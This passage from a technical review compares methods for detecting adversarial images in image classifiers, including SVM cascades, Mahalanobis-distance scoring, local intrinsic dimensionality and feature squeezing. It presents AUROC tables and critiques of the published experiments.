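Yun and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. The L∞ budgets were 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD, or about 13 and 5 brightness steps out of 255. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset and attack | Recovery test | Logit test | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
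| CIFAR-10, CW | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

The combined score is the safest choice if the attack is unknown, but on ImageNet it did worse against CW than either test alone.

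The evidence for the underlying assumption is mixed. On CIFAR-10, some attacks produced sharp peaks in the reconstruction error at particular layers. PGD and Square Attack produced smoother curves, closer to those of clean images, and Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks act mainly on the logits. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the AutoAttack result, because AutoAttack begins with a version of PGD and the recovery test detected nearly all of its images. A difference in perturbation size might explain the discrepancy. In a separate experiment, the recovery test improved as the perturbation budget increased, while the logit test got worse.

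The choice of layers mattered less than it did for layer regression. Starting both tests at the same layer, instead of choosing the best starting layer for each, reduced the average AUROC by at most 0.013. Smaller reconstruction networks did slightly better on average than larger ones.

Yun and colleagues report computation in operations and parameters instead of seconds. On CIFAR-10, their detector needs 0.49 billion operations per image and 2.59 million parameters. It is small for its field, since BEYOND, a rival detector that uses a separate pre-trained network, needs 20.6 million parameters. But it still has about one and a half times as many parameters as the classifier, ResNet-110, and the logit test has to run the classifier again for every transformation.

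### Training on several layers at once

Detectors can also learn from several layers directly, without predicting one from another. Li and Li first came close to building a much simpler detector. Adversarial images were close to the centre along the main directions of the late VGG layer, but some of them lay five or ten standard deviations out along the minor ones. A classifier trained on those minor directions separated clean from adversarial images with more than 99% accuracy.

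They abandoned it because the minor directions contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there and still fool the classifier. These directions are a real network's counterpart to the vertical axis in the two-dimensional example, and they have the same weakness.

#### A cascade of SVMs

Li and Li used the convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of values. They summarised each grid by its minimum, maximum and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and added the average size of the activations along each principal direction. This gives about six numbers per filter, however large the grid.

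A linear SVM reads these statistics at the first layer and accepts the images that are clearly clean. The rest go on to a second SVM, which also has the statistics from the next layer, and so on. An image counts as adversarial only if every stage passes it on. If stage i passes on a share fᵢ of the clean images that reach it and a share tᵢ of the adversarial ones, the rates for the whole cascade are

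false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

true positive rate = t₁ × t₂ × … × t_K

The design reduces false alarms quickly. If each stage passes on 30% of the clean images it receives, three stages leave a false positive rate of 2.7%. But missed attacks also add up. Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of adversarial images in AlexNet and 98% in VGG-16. That leaves 86% of them after AlexNet's five stages and 83% after the nine used in VGG-16.

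Li and Li trained this detector on 45,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 2,000 adversarial ones made with L-BFGS, an early attack that uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a small change to the image. They also trained an SVM on each layer separately, so theirs is one of the few experiments to compare single layers with a combination of layers on the same images.

In AlexNet, detection accuracy rose from 57.5% at the earliest convolutional layer to 79.0% at the last. In VGG-16, it peaked at 84.1% at the second of the nine layers and was between 71% and 75% in the last five. The best single layer therefore depended on the classifier. The full cascade was 83.4% accurate on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16, which is 4 to 7 percentage points higher than the best single layer. Li and Li did not include the penultimate layer in this comparison.

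The test set had 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 71.4% accurate. Unless Li and Li balanced the two groups before computing accuracy, several of the single-layer results are no better than that. The cascade's AUROC of 0.907 on AlexNet doesn't depend on the ratio of clean to adversarial images.

In a later test on ResNet-50, the cascade trained on DeepFool images reached an AUROC above 0.90 and found nearly all the adversarial images within three layers. DeepFool had been the hardest attack for several other detectors, so early layers may be useful against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, though one experiment is weak evidence.

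#### SVMs joined by another SVM

Deep neural rejection, which Sotgiu and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only clean images for training. It attaches an RBF-kernel SVM to each of several layers and trains it to recognise the classes. Each SVM gives an image one score per class, and the score falls as the image moves away from the training examples of that class. Another RBF-kernel SVM combines these scores into a final score for each class. If the highest final score is below a threshold, the system rejects the image.

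An attacked image of a cat could then receive high scores for "cat" at an early layer and for "dog" at the last one. This combination is rare in the clean images used to train the final SVM, so all of that SVM's scores should be low. The builder has to train the final SVM on scores for images that the first SVMs did not train on. Otherwise the first SVMs would look more reliable than they are.

The weak point is speed, because deep neural rejection has a set of stored examples, or prototypes, for every layer. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, replace each SVM with a radial basis function network, whose score for one class is

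s(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γᵢ) + b

The formula looks almost the same as an SVM's, but here the builder fixes the number of prototypes zᵢ in advance, and training adjusts their positions, widths γᵢ and weights wᵢ. A few well-placed prototypes can then replace many stored examples.

On a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, the results on clean images were:

| Detector | Layers read | Prototypes | Accuracy on clean images |
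|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One SVM | 1 | 5,257 | 91.5% |
| FADER version | 1 | 100 | 91.1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 3 | 25,555 | 91.3% |
| FADER version | 3 | 1,000 | 89.2% |

(Crecchi and colleagues print the total as 900, but the four parts they list add up to 1,000.) Under attack, the faster versions performed about as well as the originals.

Using three layers instead of one made the SVM version almost five times larger. The three-layer FADER version is smaller than the single-layer SVM, but it lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, however, it was more accurate than the original, at 98.9% compared with 96.1%. All the tests used small images and small classifiers, and Crecchi and colleagues set every detector to reject 10% of clean images, which is more than most systems could tolerate.

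#### A graph of the whole forward pass

The detector in *NeuroTrace* takes the most detailed input of any discussed here, a graph of the classifier's whole computation for one image. Each node stands for one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer, and stores the mean, L2 norm and sparsity of its activations. The graph leaves out nodes whose activations are too small. Edges join nodes in successive layers and carry the classifier's weights.

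A graph neural network then decides whether the image is adversarial. In each of its three layers, every node updates its description by averaging those of its neighbours, so information spreads along the connections the classifier used. The detector averages the final descriptions over the whole graph and outputs a probability.

The edge weights are the same for every image, so only the node statistics and the set of active nodes differ between images. Those statistics are similar to the ones Li and Li gave their SVMs, so training an ordinary small network on the same numbers would be a fair test of how much the graph itself contributes.

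The detector needs labelled adversarial images for training. For each CIFAR-10 attack, the experimenters trained it on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs from a ResNet-20 and tested it on 200 of each. When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy and AUROC were above 0.96 for all six attacks. A false positive rate of 1% is only two of the 200 clean test images, so the experiment gives little evidence about performance at strict thresholds. The very large perturbation budget also makes detection easier than usual.

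Extracting a graph takes 15 to 25 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, and storing it takes 0.5 to 2 megabytes. That is thousands of times more storage than ResNet-20's 64 penultimate activations, which fit in 256 bytes.

### What the extra layers cost

The table lists what each detector needs.

| Detector | Adversarial images for training | Image classifiers tested | Reported size or cost |
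|---|---|---|---|
| Layer regression | No | Three convolutional, three transformers | 0.0004 s per image |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | No | ResNet-110, DenseNet-121 | 2.59 million parameters on CIFAR-10 |
| Li and Li's cascade | Yes | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 | One SVM per layer used |
| Deep neural rejection | No | Two small convolutional networks | 25,555 prototypes on CIFAR-10 |
| FADER, three layers | No | The same two | 1,000 prototypes on CIFAR-10 |
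| *NeuroTrace* | Yes | ResNet-20 | 15–25 ms and 0.5–2 MB per image |

Computation is the smallest problem, at least for the faster methods. Layer regression, for example, adds less than a millisecond. Memory can be a bigger problem, because a system that normally discards early activations has to keep them until the detector has used them.

Fitting a detector to more layers is harder, because early convolutional layers can have hundreds of thousands of activations and a builder may have only a few thousand adversarial images to learn from. The more successful detectors reduce each layer to a single distance or error, a score for each class, or a few statistics per filter before combining it with others. The AlexNet experiment joined the raw activations instead, and its detectors did worse than chance. A builder who wants to add layers should probably summarise each one first.

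Extra layers also tie a detector more closely to one classifier design. Even a penultimate-layer detector needs retraining for a new classifier, but layer regression can also need a new choice of layers and slices. Mumcu and Yilmaz even used different layers of DeiT for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On DeiT, the detector was useful with well-chosen layers but did only about as well as chance with poorly chosen ones.

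Mumcu and Yilmaz, and Yun and colleagues, compare their detectors with many others, but neither team tests against a small network trained on labelled penultimate activations from the same classifier, which is the comparison a builder would most like to see. Their scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are higher than many of the penultimate-layer results, but the attacks, budgets and classifiers differ. When researchers compared one layer with several on the same images, using several gave modest gains. AUROC rose by 0.02 on AlexNet, with help from labelled attacks, and accuracy rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in Li and Li's cascade.

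Earlier layers are most worth reading when an attack makes the penultimate activations look normal for the wrong class. When an attack leaves clear traces in the penultimate layer, a detector that reads only that layer is simpler to build and to move to another classifier. Adding another layer is then worthwhile only if it catches more attacks on held-out images at the same false positive rate.

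## How does a trained detector compare with Mahalanobis-distance scoring?

On the penultimate layer of AlexNet, the Mahalanobis distance did better than five other anomaly scores, all fitted without adversarial images. The best-known detector built on this distance comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). It also adjusts the image slightly and combines layers using weights learned from adversarial examples, so the full method is partly a trained detector.

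### Measuring the distance

The plain distance needs only one layer of the classifier and its clean training images:

1. Average the activations of each class's training images to get a mean μ_c for each class c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix S for all the classes together. It records how much each activation varies around its class mean and how the activations vary together.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance from its activations to every class mean, scaled by S.
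4. Keep the smallest of these distances and flag the image if it is above a threshold.

With N training images, of which N_c belong to class c, the formulas are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)

S = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

d²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where each sum over i covers the images in class c.

Suppose there are two activations and a single class with its mean at (0, 0). The activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is then a²/4 + b²/0.25, which is 1 for (2, 0) and 4 for (0, 1). The point (0, 1) is nearer to the mean by ordinary distance, but it is more unusual because clean images vary so little in that direction.

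### One covariance for all classes

The classes share S because CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each. Each class has only 500, and 500 points vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so in a layer of 512 activations the matrix would have no inverse. The 50,000 training images together are enough to estimate a shared one.

The shared matrix also connects the distance to the classifier's final layer. The squared distance to class c expands to

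hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term, hᵀS⁻¹h, is the same for every class. If each class has a Gaussian (normal) distribution with covariance S, this term cancels out of the class probabilities, which are then exactly those of a softmax classifier with weights S⁻¹μ_c. The distance still includes the term, so it can be large even when the classifier gives one label a probability close to 1.

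Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax, so Lee and colleagues infer that a softmax classifier's activations may be roughly Gaussian, although other distributions can lead to softmax too. To check this, they labelled test images by the nearest class mean and found about the same accuracy as with softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accepts this result as support for the assumption.

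Accurate classification by nearest class mean is only weak evidence that the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis scoring holds well enough for detection. A correct label only requires an image to be closer to the right mean than to the others, while a detector's false positive rate depends on how often clean images lie far from every mean. Experimenters can avoid relying on the assumption by setting the threshold on held-out clean images.

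### When is the best detector linear?

Suppose that clean activations are Gaussian with mean m₀, adversarial activations are Gaussian with mean m₁, and both have covariance S. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds that an image is adversarial are

(m₁ − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹h − ½(m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₁ − m₀ᵀS⁻¹m₀)

If clean and adversarial activations are Gaussian with the same covariance S, the best possible detector using these activations is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression fits. Logistic regression learns the weights directly from labelled examples, without computing S. The Mahalanobis distance score uses S and the clean mean but not the adversarial mean m₁, so after scaling by S it treats shifts in all directions alike.

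In the example above, suppose an attack moves the average from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The log-odds become 4b − 2, where b is the second activation. The linear detector has an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.816 for the distance score. The gap widens in larger layers, as in the earlier example with 512 activations.

If a different attack moves the average to (0, −1), the distance score still has an AUROC of 0.816. The AUROC of the linear detector, which was trained on the first attack, falls to 0.079 because it treats a low second activation as a sign of a clean image.

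Real adversarial activations may spread out more than clean ones. The best boundary is then curved, and a small neural network may beat logistic regression. A single linear detector can also miss attacks that shift each class in a different direction, whereas the Mahalanobis score measures each image's distance from its nearest class.

### Adjusting the image and combining layers

Before measuring the final distance, Lee and colleagues change every pixel value slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class:

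x̂ = x − η · sign(∇ₓ d²(x))

This step has the same form as an FGSM step, but it makes the image look more normal to the detector. It helps if it reduces the distances of clean images more than those of abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues used validation images to choose the step size η from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

They then repeat the whole calculation at the end of each block of the classifier. Early layers have too many activations for a covariance matrix, so they first average each feature map over the image, leaving one number per channel. The combined score is a weighted sum

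α₁d₁² + α₂d₂² + … + α_L d_L²

where d_ℓ² is the distance at layer ℓ after the adjustment. Logistic regression chooses the weights α from labelled clean and adversarial images, so layers that don't help can get weights near zero.

Lee and colleagues measured how much each addition helped detect unfamiliar images, using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar photographs from SVHN. The plain distance on the final features had an AUROC of 0.939. The adjustment alone raised this to 0.983, the extra layers alone to 0.984, and both together to 0.991. With both additions, the detector caught 96.4% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false positive rate, up from 54.5%.

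For adversarial images, their layer-by-layer results on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet show that earlier layers often beat the final features at detecting DeepFool.

### Results by dataset and attack

Lee and colleagues fitted the logistic regression on 10% of each test set and tested it on the rest. The training data contained clean images, adversarial images and copies with random noise. Each cell below shows two AUROCs, the first with weights fitted on the same attack and the second with weights fitted on FGSM images only.

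| Classifier and dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.969 / 0.964 | 0.853 / 0.820 | 0.918 / 0.910 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.996 | 0.972 / 0.954 | 0.957 / 0.722 | 0.922 / 0.867 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.834 / 0.834 | 0.873 / 0.880 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.992 / 0.983 | 0.776 / 0.756 | 0.871 / 0.862 |
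| DenseNet, SVHN | 0.999 | 0.993 / 0.991 | 0.951 / 0.935 | 0.970 / 0.970 |

The detector found nearly all FGSM and BIM images, but these attacks made large changes, with an average L∞ size between 0.21 and 0.26. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that is about seven or eight times the common budget of 8/255. Classifiers often divide pixel values by their standard deviation first. If the changes were measured after that step, they would be smaller on the 0-to-1 scale, though probably still above 8/255.

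Weights fitted on FGSM worked almost as well on BIM as weights fitted on BIM. Performance dropped most on DeepFool with the two ResNets for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The distances at each layer stayed the same, so the drop came from the trained part of the detector, including the choice of η.

(The paper's introduction describes 95.8% as the share of CW images caught at a 5% false positive rate. The results table gives the same figure as the AUROC, which seems to be the correct reading.)

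Even a detector with only a few trained weights can fail badly on an attack it wasn't trained on. Another detector in the same experiment used trained weights to combine Feinman and colleagues' density score with the classifier's confidence. On BIM images for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC was 0.968 with weights fitted on BIM and 0.031 with weights fitted on FGSM. With the FGSM weights, it almost always ranked a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one, probably because the two attacks can shift the classifier's confidence in opposite directions.

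None of the detectors in this comparison was trained on the raw activations. Gorbett and Blanchard trained a linear SVM on raw activations, and it had a higher AUROC on L2 CW images for CIFAR-10 than Lee and colleagues' detector, but the classifiers and attack settings were different.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The main rival in Lee and colleagues' tests was local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) had introduced as a way to detect adversarial images. LID estimates how many directions the data vary in around a given point. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it; on a flat surface, it quadruples the number. If T₁ to T_k are the distances from an image's activations to its k nearest clean neighbours, the usual estimate is

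LID = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(T_k / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹

where j runs from 1 to k − 1. With two neighbours at distances of 1 and 2, the estimate is 1.4. At distances of 1 and 1.1, it is 10.5, because neighbours at nearly equal distances are a sign of many dimensions. Adversarial images tend to have a higher LID than clean ones in hidden layers, as Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) explain in *GradID*. The detector computes LID at several layers and, like Lee and colleagues' method, combines the scores with logistic regression.

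Mahalanobis scoring had a higher AUROC than LID in 23 of the 24 tests where the weights were fitted on the attack being tested. With weights fitted on FGSM, it scored higher in all 18 tests on other attacks. LID was especially poor on BIM images for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, with an AUROC of 0.558 compared with 0.964 for Mahalanobis scoring.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also found, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against adversarial images made using a different network.

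Razmjoo and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension in the classifier's gradients instead of its activations. They report detecting at least 92.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images for each of five attacks. Their detector accepts only images whose score lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it should also flag about 20% of clean images. As they describe it, the calculation uses each image's correct label, which wouldn't be available in practice. They did not compare their method with LID or Mahalanobis scoring.

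### ENAD, a combination of three scores

*Unity is strength* combines Mahalanobis distance, LID and a one-class SVM in a detector named ENAD. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around clean activations and scores an image by its position relative to that boundary. ENAD computes all three scores at each layer and feeds them into one logistic regression, which has 12 inputs when four layers are used.

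The experiments repeated Lee and colleagues' tests with the same datasets, attacks and types of classifier. ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 tests, counting one tie, partly because the one-class SVM caught many adversarial images that the Mahalanobis detector missed, and vice versa.

ENAD lost its lead when the training data contained only FGSM images. These are the average AUROCs for BIM, DeepFool and CW over the six classifiers:

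| Score | Fitted on the same attack | Fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---:|---:|
| LID | 0.873 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.929 | 0.882 |
| One-class SVM | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| All three (ENAD) | 0.949 | 0.871 |

The worst case was BIM on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where LID had an AUROC of 0.315 and ENAD had 0.603, while the Mahalanobis distance alone reached 0.981. The logistic regression had probably given LID too much weight because LID worked so well on FGSM. Combining scores is therefore riskier when the defender can't predict the attack.

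The best layer also changed with the attack. On the DenseNets, the middle layers were best for detecting FGSM and the last layer was best for BIM, while the best layer for DeepFool and CW depended on the dataset. Weights that suit one attack may therefore emphasise the wrong layers for another.

The one-class SVM's strong results contrast with its near-chance AUROC on AlexNet. According to the ENAD paper, preprocessing the activations and carefully tuning the settings were essential to its performance.

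### Mahalanobis scoring as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use Lee and colleagues' detector as a baseline. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* tries to improve its distance measure by giving each class its own covariance matrix, with some structure shared between classes, and by leaving unusual training examples or individual activations out of the estimate. This version did at least as well as the baselines in easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM attacks on CIFAR-10, but worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. The team suspects that the covariance estimates became unstable with so many classes and activations, a problem that a single shared matrix reduces.

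*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares Mahalanobis scoring with a method that adds random noise to the image, using medical scans. Mahalanobis scoring was less accurate and raised more false alarms on all three classifiers. The comparison was not quite even, because the experimenters used three layers of the two convolutional networks but only one layer of the vision transformer, where using more would have taken too much computation.

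In discussing earlier research, *AEGIS* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Mahalanobis and LID detectors often get worse on deeper networks and more complex data, but it does not test this claim. Lee and colleagues' results fit the claim only in part. Their detector did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool and CW, but their largest dataset for these tests had only 100 classes of small images.

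### Where each has the advantage

A detector trained on penultimate activations has the advantage over Mahalanobis scoring when the defender has plenty of examples of the expected attack and the attack shifts activations in a consistent direction. The detector can also be smaller. For ResNet-50's 2,048 activations and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Mahalanobis scoring stores about 2.1 million distinct entries for the shared covariance matrix and another 2 million for the class means. That is about 20 times as many numbers as the neural network with 100 hidden units stores.

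Computing the plain Mahalanobis distance takes little time, as does running a small trained detector. Lee and colleagues' image adjustment is slower because, for each layer, it calculates a gradient with respect to the pixels and then runs the adjusted image through the classifier again.

Distance scoring is the safer choice when adversarial examples are scarce. A defender with none can still use the distance from a single layer. A defender with a few hundred can use logistic regression to combine the distances from several layers, since it needs only one weight per layer and a constant. A detector trained on 2,048 raw activations with so few examples would risk overfitting.

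Distance scoring can also detect images from unfamiliar classes, which a detector trained only on attacks isn't trained to flag. When Lee and colleagues fitted their layer weights on FGSM images, the CIFAR-10 ResNet's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.995 on three sets of unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-100 ResNet's was 0.823 to 0.879, compared with at least 0.982 when they fitted the weights on the unfamiliar images.

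## How does a trained detector compare with feature squeezing?

Trained detectors and Mahalanobis scoring use a classifier's hidden layers, but feature squeezing needs only its output. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed simplifying an image, classifying the original and simplified versions, and flagging the image if the two outputs differ too much. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker opportunities to construct adversarial images.

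### From two outputs to one score

The detector works in four steps:

1. Make one or more simplified, or "squeezed", copies of the image.
2. Run the classifier on the original and on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. This sum is the L1 distance.
4. Flag the image if the largest of these distances is above a threshold.

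If p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and gⱼ is the jth squeezer, the score is

s(x) = maxⱼ ‖p(x) − p(gⱼ(x))‖₁

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of squeezer. The first reduces colour depth by rounding every colour value to fewer levels. With four bits, the usual 256 levels become 16, spaced 17 apart, so a value of 100 rounds to 102. If an attack raises the value to 108, it still rounds to 102 and the change disappears, but if the attack lowers it to 92, it rounds to 85 and the change roughly doubles. Rounding therefore erases some of an attack's small, coordinated changes and enlarges others, leaving a cruder pattern that may no longer fool the classifier.

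The second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it, often 2 × 2 pixels. This removes a single altered pixel among similar neighbours. The third, non-local means, averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

The L1 distance ranges from 0 to 2. If a two-class classifier gives an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and its squeezed copy (0.2, 0.8), the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. For another image, the outputs are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.93, 0.07), and the distance is 0.04.

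Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of one set of clean images scored above it. The threshold was 1.14 for their CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.21 for ImageNet, so a score of 1.4 would be flagged on either, but not 0.04. On MNIST, a score of 0.04 would be flagged too, because squeezing a clean digit hardly changes the output and the threshold was only 0.0029.

A detector with a threshold above 1 can miss attacks that fool the classifier with low confidence. Suppose an attack stops just past the class boundary, with probabilities of 0.51 for the wrong class and 0.49 for the right one. Even if squeezing makes the classifier certain of the right class, the distance is only 1.02, and the CIFAR-10 detector accepts the image. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident mistakes where they could, reasoning that a system could easily reject low-confidence ones. A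 system that uses their threshold therefore needs a separate check for low confidence.

### Which attacks does squeezing miss?

Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, except for one or two that didn't work on a given dataset. The table gives results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset and includes only attacks that succeeded.

| Dataset and classifier | Squeezers | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
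|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 7-layer network | 1-bit colour, median | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using adversarial images, but they chose the squeezers by comparing detection rates across the attacks, which may slightly inflate the results. They also had only about 50 test images per attack.

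The detector caught far fewer attacks at stricter thresholds. On CIFAR-10, it caught 61.9% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 1.28%. On MNIST, it caught 78.8% at a false positive rate of 0.40%.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are the true positive rates on CIFAR-10, with each squeezer used alone and then with all three:

| Attack | 5-bit colour | 2 × 2 median | Non-local means | All three |
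|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| BIM | 5.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CW, L2 | 80.9% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 100% |
| CW, L∞ | 37.7% | 98.1% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| CW, few pixels | 9.6% | 98.1% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| JSMA, few pixels | 4.1% | 83.7% | 28.6% | 83.7% |

Colour reduction misses attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, because large changes survive the rounding. Median smoothing catches most of these attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 83.6% of adversarial images by itself across all eleven attacks, less than one percentage point below the full combination.

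Feature squeezing does surprisingly poorly on FGSM and BIM, since both are simpler attacks than CW. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make changes too large for the squeezers to undo. FGSM's average L2 change on CIFAR-10 was indeed large, at 0.86 compared with 0.29 for the L2 version of CW. But the explanation doesn't fit BIM, which changed images less than the L∞ version of CW did (0.37 against 0.45) and was still much harder to detect.

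A better explanation may be that some attacks change the image more than is needed to fool the classifier. CW looks for the smallest change that works, so losing part of that change can undo the attack. FGSM and BIM use their budget even when a smaller change would be enough. After median smoothing, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled between 83% and 88% of the CW images correctly, but only 56% of the BIM images and 38% of the FGSM images. If the squeezed copy gets the same wrong label as the original, the two outputs agree and the score stays low.

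Trained detectors have roughly the opposite weakness to feature squeezing. For the detectors described earlier, FGSM was among the easiest attacks to detect, while DeepFool and CW were often harder.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) also suggests that feature squeezing is weak against repeated gradient attacks. Its statistical test caught 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a false positive rate of about 1%. For feature squeezing, it reports detection rates of 55% and 64% at a false positive rate of about 5%. Those two detection rates match Xu and colleagues' results for BIM, so the paper is probably comparing its own new tests with published numbers from other classifiers.

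### Needs and costs

A trained detector needs adversarial images to train on, and some attacks generate them slowly. On Xu and colleagues' desktop computer, FGSM took 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the L2 version of CW took about 10 seconds. At those speeds, generating 10,000 training images would take about three minutes with FGSM and 29 hours with CW. Feature squeezing doesn't need adversarial images for training, although testing the squeezers on some attacks would be wise.

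The trained detector also needs access to the classifier's activations. Squeezing works with any classifier that reports class probabilities, including one available only as an online service, but the user then has to pay for an extra query for each squeezed copy.

Once the system is running, the trained detector needs far less computation than feature squeezing. Three squeezers require three extra passes through the classifier for every image. One pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications, so the extra passes take about 12 billion. The detector with 100 hidden units described earlier needs about 205,000, or nearly 60,000 times fewer. A graphics card can process the squeezed copies together, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

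The two designs also raise false alarms for different reasons. A trained detector flags a clean image whose activations resemble those of the adversarial examples it was trained on, while feature squeezing flags a clean image that the classifier can't recognise once the fine detail is removed. Such images are not rare, since median smoothing lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Both designs are vulnerable to an attacker who knows about them.

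### HAWKEYE trains a detector on the difference

The L1 distance reduces the change in the output to one number. Suppose squeezing changes three class probabilities by (0.3, −0.3, 0) for one image and by (0, −0.3, 0.3) for another. Both have a distance of 0.6, even if the first pattern is typical of attacks and the second is common in clean images. In *HAWKEYE*, Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019) therefore gave the whole pattern to a small trained network.

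Their detector reads the difference between two sets of logits,

Z(x) = z(x) − z(x_q)

where x_q is a copy of the image with reduced colour depth. Logits keep information that softmax removes. If squeezing lowers every logit by 5, for example, the probabilities don't change at all, but Z(x) does.

The network has four fully connected layers. It has 341 parameters for the ten classes of MNIST and about 1.1 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Koo and colleagues trained it on clean images and on FGSM images with many budgets, so HAWKEYE needs adversarial examples for training, in addition to a second pass through the classifier.

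Koo and colleagues found that the rounding has to suit the size of the attack. A detector for MNIST that rounded values down to multiples of 16 caught every FGSM image with a budget of 8/255 but only 7% of those with a budget of 16/255. One that used multiples of 128 caught every image at 32/255 but only 11% at 2/255. For their main tests, they chose multiples of 64, which leave four levels per colour.

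HAWKEYE had an AUROC of 0.99 on MNIST, compared with 0.96 for feature squeezing. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.97 and 0.43. An AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing and far below the 0.942 that Xu and colleagues reported for feature squeezing. HAWKEYE's large lead is over a weak form of squeezing. Koo and colleagues tested both detectors only on FGSM and BIM, the two attacks that squeezing handles worst, and their version of squeezing seems to have used colour reduction alone. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, reducing colours to four levels caught 13% of FGSM images and 51% of BIM images.

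#### Requiring two detectors to agree

Xu and colleagues flag an image if any squeezer produces a large difference. To reduce false alarms, Koo and colleagues trained a second detector with coarser rounding and flagged an image only if both detectors did. The false positive rate fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on MNIST and from 18.2% to 8.8% on ImageNet.

If the two detectors made mistakes independently, their combined false positive rate would be the product of their individual rates. That product is 0.2% on MNIST, which matches the observed rate, but about 3.5% on ImageNet, which is lower than the observed rate. On ImageNet, the detectors evidently tend to raise false alarms on the same images, so adding more detectors would reduce false alarms less than the multiplication suggests. Requiring both detectors to flag an image also let more attacks through. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, about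 40% of attempted attacks on ImageNet fooled the classifier and passed the pair of detectors.

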